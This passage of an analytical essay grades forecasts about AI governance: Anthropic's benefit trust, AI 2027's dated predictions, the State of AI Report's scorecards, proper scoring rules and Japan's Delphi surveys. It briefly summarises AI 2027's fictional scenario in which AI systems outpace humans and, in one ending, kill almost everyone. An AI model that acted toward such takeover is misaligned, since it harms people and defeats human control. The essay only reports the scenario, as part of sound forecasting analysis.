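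Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the listing has removed most of outside investors' ability to weaken the trust, which answers much of the original criticism. But the people who can now overrule the trust run the company it is supposed to check. In the filing, Anthropic calls the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and says that the provisions for transferring the trust's shares preserve flexibility. This is a reason to have confidence in the founders, but it doesn't show that the trust could stop them.

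The evidence is strongest on slow appointments, of both trustees and directors. Jason Matheny left the trust in December 2023 and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, left in April 2024. The next trustee, Fontaine, joined in June 2025, so the trust had only three of its five members for more than a year. During that time it gained the right to elect a board majority. Stein-Perlman asked in 2024 why the first director had come so late, and found no answer in the certificate. The delays may be defensible because careful selection takes time, as when Anthropic's board spent a year searching for the first trustees. The trust has also worked faster recently, appointing two directors in early 2026 and two trustees between July and October.

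Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Trustees own no shares, but one who might later want a job at the company still has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, which could limit their independence. Nothing public suggests that the prospect of a job influenced Cuéllar's work as a trustee.

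### Right, use and effect

Suppose someone had predicted in 2023 that "the trust will control Anthropic's board by the end of 2025". One grader could mark it correct, because the trust had held the right to elect a majority since November 2024. Another could mark it wrong, because only two trust directors were on the board at the end of 2025. A third could refuse to grade it until someone showed that the trust had changed what the company did. The phrase covers three milestones, and each needs its own resolution criterion:

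| Milestone | Evidence that would settle it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The right exists | The certificate of incorporation | Met in November 2024 |
| The trust uses the right | A list of sitting directors and who elected them | Met in April 2026, reversed in May, still reversed on 7 October |
| The trust changes a decision | Records of a proposal before and after the trust or its directors objected | Unknown |

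Anyone can check the first milestone by ordering the certificate from Delaware, although the funding trigger made its date hard to predict. The evidence for the second is mostly public. Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Narasimhan, but it did not say who had chosen Liddell when it announced his appointment, so loops had to work it out by elimination. A single resignation undid the second milestone, so a grader also needs to record whether a completed step lasts.

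Outsiders can rarely check whether the trust influences the company's decisions. Under Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024, managers had to inform the trust about their safety decisions before releasing a significantly more capable model, and to consult it on changes to the policy. A record of those consultations would show that they took place, but not whether they changed any decision. If the trust's directors persuaded managers to delay a model by two months, the public would see only a later release. Managers might also drop a plan because they expected an objection, leaving no dispute to record. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the lack of public conflict whether the trust works well or does nothing.

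Visible conflict doesn't prove lasting influence either. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days, under pressure from employees and investors, the board agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

The most informative case would be one in which the public benefit costs Anthropic a lot of money, which the director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute calls "the real test" in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Experts in the same Associated Press report say the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Delaware requires public benefit corporations to report to shareholders on their public purpose at least every two years, but the company writes that report itself and need not describe what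 the trust did. Outsiders could test the trust better if the trustees published a yearly statement of the advice they gave and what the company did with it. The statement could leave out commercial secrets and still identify one decision that the company changed after the trust objected.

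## AI 2027 and the State of AI Report: predictions graded after the fact

Anthropic could choose when to give its trust more seats, but forecasters don't control the events they date. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) and the State of AI Report (2026) both made well-known predictions about AI technology and governments, and both have since graded their own predictions. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a story about the next few years of AI with a date on every chapter. The State of AI Report is a yearly review of the field that has ended with a list of predictions since 2018.

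### The governance events in AI 2027

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. By the end of 2027 they are much better than the best humans at every mental task. Governments react along the way:

| Scenario date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China starts to nationalise AI research, pooling its companies' researchers and computing power |
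| Mid-2026 | OpenBrain's security is good enough to stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff, but not foreign states |
| Late 2026 | The US Department of Defense starts to expand its direct contracts with OpenBrain |
| February 2027 | OpenBrain briefs officials on a model with strong hacking skills; Chinese spies steal the model; the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team |
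| May 2027 | The defence contract requires OpenBrain's staff to get security clearances within two months |
| August 2027 | The White House tightens chip export limits and draws up plans to seize rival companies' data centres for OpenBrain; US diplomats consider an arms-control treaty, but Chinese overtures lead nowhere |
| October 2027 | After a leak, company and government representatives form a joint committee to manage OpenBrain |

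The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing, and AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and people stay in control. Both include a later deal between the United States and China.

### What the authors claimed for the dates

AI 2027 aimed for "predictive accuracy", but its authors also wrote that they were depicting one of many possible futures. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their modal year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that their medians were somewhat later. A modal year is the single most likely year, but it can still be unlikely. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less, 2027 is her modal year even though she thinks there is an 85% chance that AGI will arrive in another year or never.

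In *50*, an episode of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2026), co-author Eli Lifland explained where the dates came from. When the team started writing in early 2024, the timeline matched the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. His median had moved later by the time they published, but rewriting the story for 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. One of the authors, commenting on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, placed the scenario at roughly his 80th percentile for how fast AI would progress. He therefore saw about a one-in-five chance of faster progress, and should have expected most of the dates to prove too early.

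Lifland also said that on the most important points, including government involvement, the authors tried to write what they thought most likely. They then filled in details that they knew were individually unlikely.

Choosing the most likely event at every step would have caused a different error, which Lifland illustrated with a 3% monthly chance of something "super crazy". A writer who chooses the likelier outcome each month will never include such an event. But the chance of at least one over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is 63%, so the story would be calmer than the world is likely to be. The authors tried to correct for this by including some surprises. A grader should expect some of these not to happen and others to happen instead.

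### The authors grade themselves

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project reviewed the first nine months of its own scenario. For each measurable prediction, it estimated how fast the world had moved compared with the scenario. It had expected the best score on a programming test to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The project concluded that progress overall was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

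That number depends on how the authors combined the results. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. They averaged by category so that computing power would not dominate, and got 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking their median 84%. To their credit, the authors preferred the lower figure and explained why.

They then recalculated the story's dates at 65% of its original pace. The 21 months from April 2025 to the end of 2026 become 32, so the story's events of 2027 would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029.

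We can learn almost nothing about governance from the 65% figure, because the story has hardly any governance events before mid-2026. Stretching the calendar would move the joint committee from October 2027 to about February 2029, but that assumes officials respond to AI at the same point in its development as in the story. They may respond sooner because of a scandal or later because of an election.

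In the summer of 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may come from the choice of predictions, since the update left out several older ones, including the mid-2025 test scores, which had been among the furthest behind.

They also redefined their AI forecasts, which now give the dates when AI milestones would arrive if development went "as fast as is technically feasible", with no government slowing it down. If a government does slow AI development, the forecasts can't be scored. Anyone who uses these dates in a governance roadmap has to add an estimate of how likely governments are to intervene.

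### The governance events in December 2026

Three of the governance events in the table were due by the end of 2026. On a strict reading, only one has happened.

**China did not centralise its AI research in mid-2026, when AI 2027 said it would.** The summer update called that chapter "more of a miss". Its authors said they were not experts on China but would probably have heard if the Communist Party had merged the country's AI projects. The chapter was more accurate about China's technical position. It had put Chinese models about six months behind American ones, and a later estimate put the gap at about four. The authors also thought their figure of 12% for China's share of the world's AI computing power still looked reasonable.

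**Company security was also behind the forecast.** In AI 2027, OpenBrain reaches the third of five levels on RAND's security scale by mid-2026. The authors judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not, because neither was yet secure against AI agents. They added that the companies might be doing better at the narrower task of protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

The Pentagon signed contracts with leading AI developers earlier than AI 2027 predicted. It signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model*, three months after AI 2027 was published and more than a year before the scenario date. OpenAI announced its own deal on 27 February 2026, according to *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026). Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending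 stand in 2026?* (2026) found that the Pentagon's AI spending had grown so much that other agencies' spending was "effectively" a rounding error. This is weaker evidence about contracts with the leading AI developers, because the Brookings figures cover all kinds of suppliers.

*AI 2027* did not include a dispute like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, had summarised its politics in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* as the government pushing AI companies into "more of a defense-contractor-like relationship". In early 2026 the Pentagon instead labelled Anthropic, one of its contractors, a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge blocked the designation.

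FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update*, an outside review from April 2026, treated this dispute as a sign that the later chapters were also coming true. It compared the blacklisting of Anthropic with the story's clearances of May 2027, when OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety. It also pointed out that the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. In the story, officials plan to use the same law in August 2027.

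These matches are loose. In the story, OpenBrain loses some employees but stays close to the government, whereas the Pentagon tried to cut off a whole company. The fictional officials want to use the law to give the leading company more computers, while the real officials wanted to make a company drop its safety restrictions. FutureSearch also places the defence contracts in the story's early 2026 chapter, although they appear under late 2026. If an event counts as a match even when the chapter, company or purpose differs, a story this long will match a lot of news. FutureSearch's reviewer admitted that he could not measure how many details were right.

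Three more events have real counterparts, though their dates have not yet arrived:

- **Chip limits.** Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia in November 2026 after the United States tightened its rules, according to a news item collected in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). This fits the August 2027 chapter nine months early. But chips had been central to US export controls since 2022, so further tightening was an easy prediction.
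- **Talks with China.** Chinese overtures lead nowhere in the story, whereas the real talks have produced a regular dialogue and an incident channel, though no treaty.
- **Oversight.** The US defence act for 2026 requires an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials to make policy on advanced AI, LawAI explains. It is a committee within the Pentagon and does not manage any company, so it should not count as OpenBrain's joint committee.

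### A tracker with no label for failure

An independent website has tried to follow the whole story. As Apolo's *AI 2027 in 2026* (2026) describes, it breaks the scenario into 53 predictions and gives each one of six labels. The count in April 2026 was:

| Label | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The tracker's headline result was that 27 of the 53 predictions (51%) were confirmed, ahead or on track. But a prediction that is "on track" could still fail. Excluding the nine that nobody could test yet, only 17 of 44 (39%) were confirmed or ahead. Counting "on track" and "emerging" as successes too raises this to 40 of 44 (91%), so the verdict on the story depends heavily on which labels count as success.

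None of the tracker's six labels means "wrong". "Behind" comes closest, but it implies that the event is still coming. "Emerging" is vaguer, because it can cover anything from a near miss to a faint resemblance. A grader could have called Chinese centralisation "emerging" in mid-2026 because of any new state support for AI companies, and could still call it that in 2028. The tracker publishes evidence for and against each label and notes what would change it, so readers can challenge individual decisions. But they also need a rule for when a prediction has run out of time. For example, the label could change to "missed" if China's government had not ordered its AI companies to pool their research by 31 December 2026.

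Grading predictions before their deadline also favours the forecaster. A prediction that something will happen by the end of 2027 can be confirmed as soon as it happens, but it can't fail until the deadline passes. Suppose a forecast lists ten events due by then, and five will happen on time. If two have happened by the halfway point, the interim count is two successes and no failures, even though the final score will be five out of ten.

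The tracker's maintainer noticed that predictions about security and governance tended to come true early, while those about AI capabilities ran late. AI 2027's own review found a similar split: measured progress was at 65% of the expected pace, but most descriptive predictions were on pace. Governments may be reacting faster than expected, or predictions without numbers may be easier to confirm. A test score of 74.5% clearly falls short of 85%, but almost any new defence contract can count as "scaling up". The review gave credit for the "spirit" of one prediction about AI agents, while expressing doubt that people were using the agents through workplace chat apps as much as AI 2027 had described.

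### Ten predictions about governments

The State of AI Report avoids some of these problems because each of its predictions has about a year to come true. The next report grades each prediction as a hit, a partial or a miss, with a one-line reason. A partial means the prediction was "directionally right" but failed a specific condition. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48%, or 57% if each partial counts as half a hit.

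In July 2026 the report's authors divided the predictions made up to 2024 by topic. They concluded that they were better at predicting technology and its builders than dealmakers and governments. The relevant scores, with half credit for partials, were:

| Topic | Predictions | Hits | Partials | Misses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 75% |
| Policy | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
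| Research | 16 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 63% |
| Geopolitics | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% |

Policy scored higher than research, so the case that governments are harder to predict rests on the geopolitics score, which covers only four predictions. If one of the two misses in geopolitics had been a hit, geopolitics would have scored 63%, the same as research.

The ten predictions about policy and geopolitics included four hits, three partials and three misses. The hit rate is 40%, or 55% if partials count as half. The 95% interval for the 40% rate runs from about 17% to 69%, so the forecasters could be usually wrong about governments or right two times out of three. The other 49 predictions from those years had 27 hits, or 55%, with an interval from 41% to 68%, which falls entirely within the interval for policy and geopolitics.

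These ten predictions therefore can't show that governance is harder to predict than technology. If the true success rates were 40% and 55%, a grader would need about 170 predictions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The report has averaged fewer than two policy or geopolitics predictions a year, so collecting 170 would take nearly a century.

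State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) scores the 2025 predictions on these topics as one hit, two partials and one miss. These results don't help much. They bring the total to five hits out of 14, or 36%, with an interval from 16% to 61%.

The result also depends on the topic labels. The only geopolitics hit before 2025 was a prediction that a laboratory in China would make a significant research breakthrough, which is really about technology. The report listed a missed prediction about chips in the US–China trade war under hardware, and another miss, about a major AI company changing how it is governed, under safety. Moving the first prediction out of governance and the other two in would leave governance with three hits out of 11, or 27%. A different grader might also count the hit on Nvidia's failed purchase of the chip designer Arm, which depended heavily on regulators,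 and raise the rate to 33%.

Some correct predictions were also easier to make than others. In 2023 the State of AI Report predicted limited progress on global AI governance beyond "high-level voluntary commitments". *The Calls We Got Right* counts this among the report's best predictions, because the summits at Bletchley and Seoul produced no binding rules. But most people who expected treaties to take years would have made the same prediction. The report's explanation of its method warns that predicting "nothing unusual" would score well without telling readers anything.

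Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reaches a similar conclusion about governments from an earlier scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Nardo argues that its technical predictions held up while most of its political and geopolitical ones did not. That may be right, and it would fit the slow treaties and late standards of recent years. But one author's scenario is a small sample, and its predictions depend on each other. It also includes a striking political success, since *AI 2027* credits Kokotajlo with predicting sweeping controls on chip exports.

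### Right about the direction, wrong about the date

In 2018, three years before Kokotajlo made a similar prediction about chips, the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It graded this prediction a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. The report uses this example to argue that its misses share an error of "timing, more than direction."

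The chips prediction supports that claim well, because the later event closely resembles the one they described. They also cite a 2023 prediction that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model, which they say events later overtook. But they don't say how many misses later came true, and they list other causes, such as identifying the right trend but the wrong company, and underestimating investors' enthusiasm. So the examples show that timing caused some of the misses, but not that it caused most.

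Judging direction afterwards also allows a missed prediction to be regraded as "early" whenever something similar happens, while nothing ever marks it as finally wrong. In 2019 the State of AI Report predicted that a major AI company would substantially change its governance within a year. It later graded the prediction a miss, commenting "business as usual". Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, so someone could call the prediction right but three years early, even though Anthropic did not exist when the report made it.

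A fair test of direction needs its own deadline. The author could say in advance that an event within twelve months counts as a hit, one within the following three years as "right but late", and anything later as a miss. The chips prediction would then be right but late. A grader should report the two results separately, because readers use them differently. A company choosing a factory site with a ten-year horizon could have benefited from the 2018 warning, but an investor betting on new restrictions by 2019 would have lost money.

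Forecasts can get the timing wrong in either direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that most people had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Policymakers who rely on such forecasts could have too little time, even if their legislation stays on schedule.

### Self-grading and outside grading

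People who grade their own predictions know what they meant, but they also have a reason to be generous. The State of AI Report advises readers to treat its partials "with appropriate suspicion". Suspicion is warranted for the 2025 predictions, because half of them were graded as partials, compared with eight of the previous 59. One was that Trump would issue an order to ban state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, but the report found no such Supreme Court ruling. It gave the prediction half credit even though the prediction as a whole had failed.

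The State of AI Report also gave a partial grade to its prediction that local opposition to data centres would sway certain elections in 2026. It did so before the November elections, too early to know whether the prediction was right.

Some of the hits were also graded generously. One prediction was that a type of image-recognition model would match the best existing score with a tenth of the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The model cited as proof scored 89.53%, below the existing best of 90.88%, and had about a fifth of the parameters, so it met neither condition. Another prediction originally said that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI models. According to the scorecard, the 2024 report broadened this to "acquires or builds" and counted it as a hit, although the report's stated policy is never to edit the original wording. Outsiders can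 find these problems only because the State of AI Report publishes its predictions and reasons, which most forecasters don't do.

Outside grading has different problems. The blog Second Thoughts criticised the 65% figure for AI 2027 because the authors' score for the most important measure, how much AI speeds up AI research, was only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's starting point. That revision made the score look worse, although the speed-up had grown at about the rate they expected. The reviewer corrected the article and regretted not having contacted them first. FutureSearch, which graded the scenario loosely, was not fully independent, since its forecasters had contributed to the scenario's published timeline forecasts.

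A scorecard for a different forecast, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay on the path to superintelligence, uses a better procedure. The scorecard, *Situational Awareness* (2026), states in advance what evidence would change each verdict. Where the essay is ambiguous, the grader uses the meaning a careful reader would have taken from it in 2024, not "the most defensible retreat available in hindsight". The grader also discloses an interest in attracting readers to the scorecard's website. Under this procedure, authors could still correct factual errors but could not choose a more convenient meaning for their predictions.

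### What is lost without probabilities

The State of AI Report gives no probabilities, so even accurate grading can't show whether 33 hits out of 69 is a good record. That result would show serious overconfidence if each prediction had been given an 80% chance, but it would be far better than expected if each had been given 20%. The report says that most of its predictions were of unlikely events, which would make 48% impressive, but it doesn't record how unlikely each one seemed. One of the nine predictions open for 2027 reads, in full, "AGI 2027," with no definition of AGI.

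AI 2027 also lacks probabilities in its governance chapters. Lifland estimated that he and his coauthors had given the AI systems' specific goals perhaps a 10% or 20% chance, so readers know to expect that detail to be wrong. There is no such estimate for the nationalisation of Chinese AI research. In March 2026, users of the prediction site Manifold gave it a 9% chance of happening by late 2026, in the market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*. Anyone can score that estimate, though it does not make Manifold's users better forecasters, since they had almost a year more evidence than Lifland and his coauthors.

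Probabilities also show disagreements that are hard to see in a story. In a workshop described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, six professional forecasters and five policy experts estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would build the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold, assuming that the first such system appeared in the United States by 2035. The forecasters' average was 28% and the experts' was 40%. Members of either group could have written a convincing story with or without the government in charge.

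The missing probability matters most when a predicted event doesn't happen. If AI 2027 had given Chinese nationalisation a 10% chance, its absence would be the expected outcome, whereas an 80% chance would have been a serious error about how China's leaders think.

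## How to score a dated roadmap

If a roadmap gives probabilities, a grader can measure how well its author judged the chances. But the grader must first choose the milestones and define the terms, and a grader who does either after learning the outcomes can produce almost any result.

### From a text to a set of grades

1. **Freeze the text.** Save a dated copy and score that copy, even if the author edits the original later. A revised version is a new forecast with its own score.
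2. **Extract the milestones.** List every event with a date, including the dull ones, and mark which of the dates are forecasts, since only those test foresight. If the author gave no probabilities, ask for them before the outcomes are known. A grader who decides that "will" means 90% is partly scoring her own guess.
3. **Fix the resolution criteria and the baseline.** Write both before looking at any outcomes. For an old roadmap, give this job to someone who doesn't know what happened.
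4. **Grade twice.** Two people grade every milestone without seeing each other's answers. They report how often they agreed, and a third person settles the rest.
5. **Score** the probabilities against the grades.
6. **Compare** the result with the baseline's score on the same milestones.

Raw agreement between graders can mislead, because most milestones on an ambitious roadmap fail and two careless graders will both write "not met" most of the time. Suppose two graders assess 20 milestones and agree that 3 were met and 14 were not. Of the other 3, the first grader alone marks 2 as met and the second alone marks 1. They agree on 85% of the milestones, but would agree on 65% on average if each assigned the same number of "met" and "not met" grades at random. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.85 − 0.65) / (1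 − 0.65) = 0.57. That is low enough to suggest that some criteria were vague, so the graders should publish the roadmap's score under each set of grades.

### Why the Brier score squares the gap

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the milestone happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

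Suppose a forecaster believes that a treaty has a 60% chance of being signed by a given date. If she says 60%, her expected score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If she says 90% to sound decisive, it rises to 0.33. In general, a forecaster who believes *q* and says *p* has an expected score of

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when she says what she believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule "strictly proper" if stating one's true belief is the only way to get the best expected score.

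Simpler rules lack this property. If the grader used the plain gap without squaring it, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying 60% and 0.40 for saying 100%, so she would do best by exaggerating. Counting how often she was on the right side of 50% is no better, because 51% and 99% earn the same credit. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, accept this measure only as a sanity check.

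### A roadmap that loses to "nothing happens"

Take an invented roadmap with four milestones from earlier sections. The baseline is a rival who gives every event a 10% chance.

| Milestone | Roadmap's probability | Happened? | Roadmap's squared gap | Baseline's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice published by 2 May 2025 | 0.8 | No | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| High-risk duties begin on 2 August 2026 | 0.8 | No | 0.64 | 0.01 |
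| AI convention in force by the end of 2026 | 0.5 | No | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| First session of the UN Dialogue in July 2026 | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| **Average (Brier score)** | | | **0.385** | **0.21** |

The roadmap scores worse than a rival who knew nothing about any of the four institutions, and worse than someone who said 50% each time would have. Its two confident mistakes about the EU account for 83% of its total penalty.

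With so few milestones, though, one outcome can reverse the ranking. If the Commission had published the code 69 days earlier, the roadmap would have scored 0.235 and the baseline 0.41.

The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Here the roadmap scores 1.00 and the baseline 0.65, and lower is again better. The main difference is that a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting both scores, along with calibration.

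### Choosing the baseline

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. A baseline shows how hard the questions were, but several baselines are reasonable, and they can give different results.

A "nothing changes" baseline differs from a "nothing happens" baseline because it assigns high probabilities to scheduled events. The high-risk duties were already due by statute to begin on 2 August 2026, and the UN had scheduled its Dialogue, so a "nothing changes" baseline would give those two events 90% and the other two 10%. Both baselines score 0.21 because each makes one bad mistake, "nothing happens" about the Dialogue and "nothing changes" about the duties.

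Base rates can supply a third baseline. Of the 21 agreements used earlier for the AI convention, 57% were in force after a comparable wait. A rival forecast of 57% would have a squared gap of 0.32 for the convention, worse than the roadmap's 0.25. The choice of baseline belongs in the third step because a grader who can choose afterwards can make the same roadmap look better or worse.

Weather forecasters often turn the comparison into a skill score, which is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that scores the same as the baseline and negative for one that scores worse. The formula is 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score), which gives −0.83 for the invented roadmap. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

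A skill score can reward a forecaster for reporting a probability she doesn't believe. Suppose she thinks a treaty has a 50% chance and the baseline gives it 10%. If the treaty fails, the grader divides her squared error by the baseline's 0.01, so even a modest probability sharply lowers her score. If it succeeds, the grader divides by 0.81. She therefore gets the best expected skill score by reporting about 1%. For the Brier score, this incentive weakens as the number of independent forecasts grows, but roadmaps are short. The plain difference between the two scores, 0.175 here, avoids the problem because her forecast can't change the baseline's score.

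Scores from different roadmaps are comparable only if the milestones are the same. A forecaster who correctly gives 5% to each of many unlikely events expects a Brier score of 0.0475, while one who correctly gives 50% to each of many toss-ups expects 0.25, though neither has shown more skill. Paleka and colleagues calculate that, in a set with equal numbers of both kinds, someone who predicts every rare event perfectly but learns nothing about the toss-ups scores 0.125. Someone who learns nothing about the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the toss-ups gets a better (lower) score of about 0.1.

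### Scoring a whole range of dates

A yes-or-no milestone treats a document that arrives a day late like one that never arrives. Forecasters can give more information by stating the chance that the event will have happened by each future date. Call this chance *F*(*t*), and call the actual date *T*. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*t*) − 1{*t* ≥ *T*})² d*t*.

The term 1{*t* ≥ *T*} is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. On each day, the squared expression is the Brier score for the question "has it happened yet?" *The theory of proper scoring rules*, a guide to the statistics program scoringrules, explains that the integral adds up those scores over all days. A lower result is better, and it is in years if *t* is in years.

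Suppose Anna and Ben made forecasts for the AI convention at the start of 2025. To keep the sums easy, their probabilities change only on 1 January.

| Period | Anna's chance that it is in force | Ben's chance that it is in force |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2026 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2027 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2028 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2029 onwards | 1 | 1 |

If the convention enters into force on 1 January 2028, Anna's score is 0.1² + 0.5² + 0.8² = 0.90 years. Ben's score is 0.1² + 0.3² for the years before the event, plus (0.6 − 1)² for 2028, which comes to 0.26 years. A third person who was certain of 1 January 2026 would score 2 years, because the CRPS of a single-date forecast equals the size of its error.

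### When the milestone is still open

The convention will not be in force by the end of 2026, so a grader who checks then has a censored milestone. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, show how to handle this. The grader cuts off both the forecast and the outcome at a checking date *c* and scores only what happened up to then:

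- If the event has not happened by *c*, the score is the integral of *F*(*t*)² from the start to *c*.
- If it happened at *T*, before *c*, the score is that same integral up to *T*, plus the integral of (1 − *F*(*t*))² from *T* to *c*.

At the end of 2026, Anna's score is 0.1² + 0.5² = 0.26 years and Ben's is 0.01.

Two shortcuts give worse results. Dropping unfinished milestones would leave Anna's optimism unpenalised for exactly the events that are running late. Treating the convention as if it had entered into force on the checking date would penalise Ben for expecting a long wait. He would score 0.66 and Anna 0.30, so the grader would wrongly rank Anna first.

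An earlier rule, the Survival-CRPS in *Countdown Regression* (2018), scores a forecast over all future time if the event has happened, but only up to the checking date if it has not. The paper describes the rule as proper, but Jonkers and colleagues cite later work showing that it need not be. Probability placed long after the checking date is penalized if the event comes early, but probability placed just after that date is not penalized if the event is still outstanding. A forecaster can therefore improve her expected score by moving all the probability she would place after the checking date to the day after it.

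The cut-off is also needed for milestones that may never happen. If Anna thought there was a 30% chance that the convention would never enter into force, her *F*(*t*) would level off at 0.7. If it did enter into force, her penalty would then grow by 0.09 a year forever, so the full CRPS would be infinite.

A cut-off score is the same for forecasts that differ only after the checking date, such as "probably 2035" and "never". Its size also depends on the length of the period, so one thirty-year milestone can outweigh ten short ones. Dividing by the length fixes this. Anna's 0.26 over two years becomes 0.13, her average Brier score across every day of 2025 and 2026. The grader has to set the checking date in advance, because waiting for a treaty to succeed before reviewing a forecast favors optimists.

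### Partial credit and Japan's Delphi surveys

Japan has the longest record of grading old predictions. Since 1971, it has surveyed experts about every five years on developments they expect over the next thirty years. Twelve expert panels graded the topics of the first five surveys as fully realised, partially realised or not realised (Yokoo, 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*). About 70% had been at least partially realised.

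*Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), by the Japanese research institute 未来工学研究所, gives each survey's grades about twenty years later. The last column adds half credit for partial results.

| Survey | Graded in | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 46% |
| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 52.5% |
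| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 45.5% |
| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 43.5% |
| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 39% |

The first survey ranks best if only full successes count, second if partial successes get half credit, and worst if they get full credit. The ranking therefore depends more on how graders treat partial successes than on any difference in foresight between the surveys. Changing how partial successes count also moves the State of AI Report's score from 48% to 57%.

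Panels could grade a topic "partially realised" because some of its contents had come true, or because it had come true from some viewpoints and not from others. The second reason gives panels a lot of discretion. Yokoo lists thirteen topics from the fifth survey that panels judged to have come true more than five years early, all of them only partially. One was artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process, which experts had predicted for 2017 and the panel called partially realised at the end of 2009.

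The institute found that topics about a technology's spread through society were especially likely to get partial grades, because they depend on social conditions and are hard to assess. The share of such topics rose from 19% in the first survey to 27% in the fifth. AI governance milestones are also hard to assess, since they often concern whether an institution is "effective" or a rule "widely adopted".

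The 70% figure also barely measures the accuracy of the dates. The panels did not compare expected and actual years, because it was often hard to say when a topic had come true. The expected dates for some topics kept moving later. Respondents to the second survey, in 1977, expected a way to prevent cancer from spreading through the body by 1993, and respondents to the ninth, in 2010, expected one by 2023. If it had arrived in 2008, graders would have counted the 1977 prediction as realised despite a 15-year error, which the CRPS would have recorded.

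The most recent check, 未来工学研究所's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), used a more careful design. It covered 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys. Researchers gave each topic an initial grade and searched press releases and news articles for evidence. They then sent experts an online questionnaire about the topics they couldn't grade objectively, and specialists reviewed the results in meetings and interviews. Again, about 70% of the topics had come true at least in part. The sample included 147 topics that earlier graders had marked as unrealised, which made the test slightly harder.

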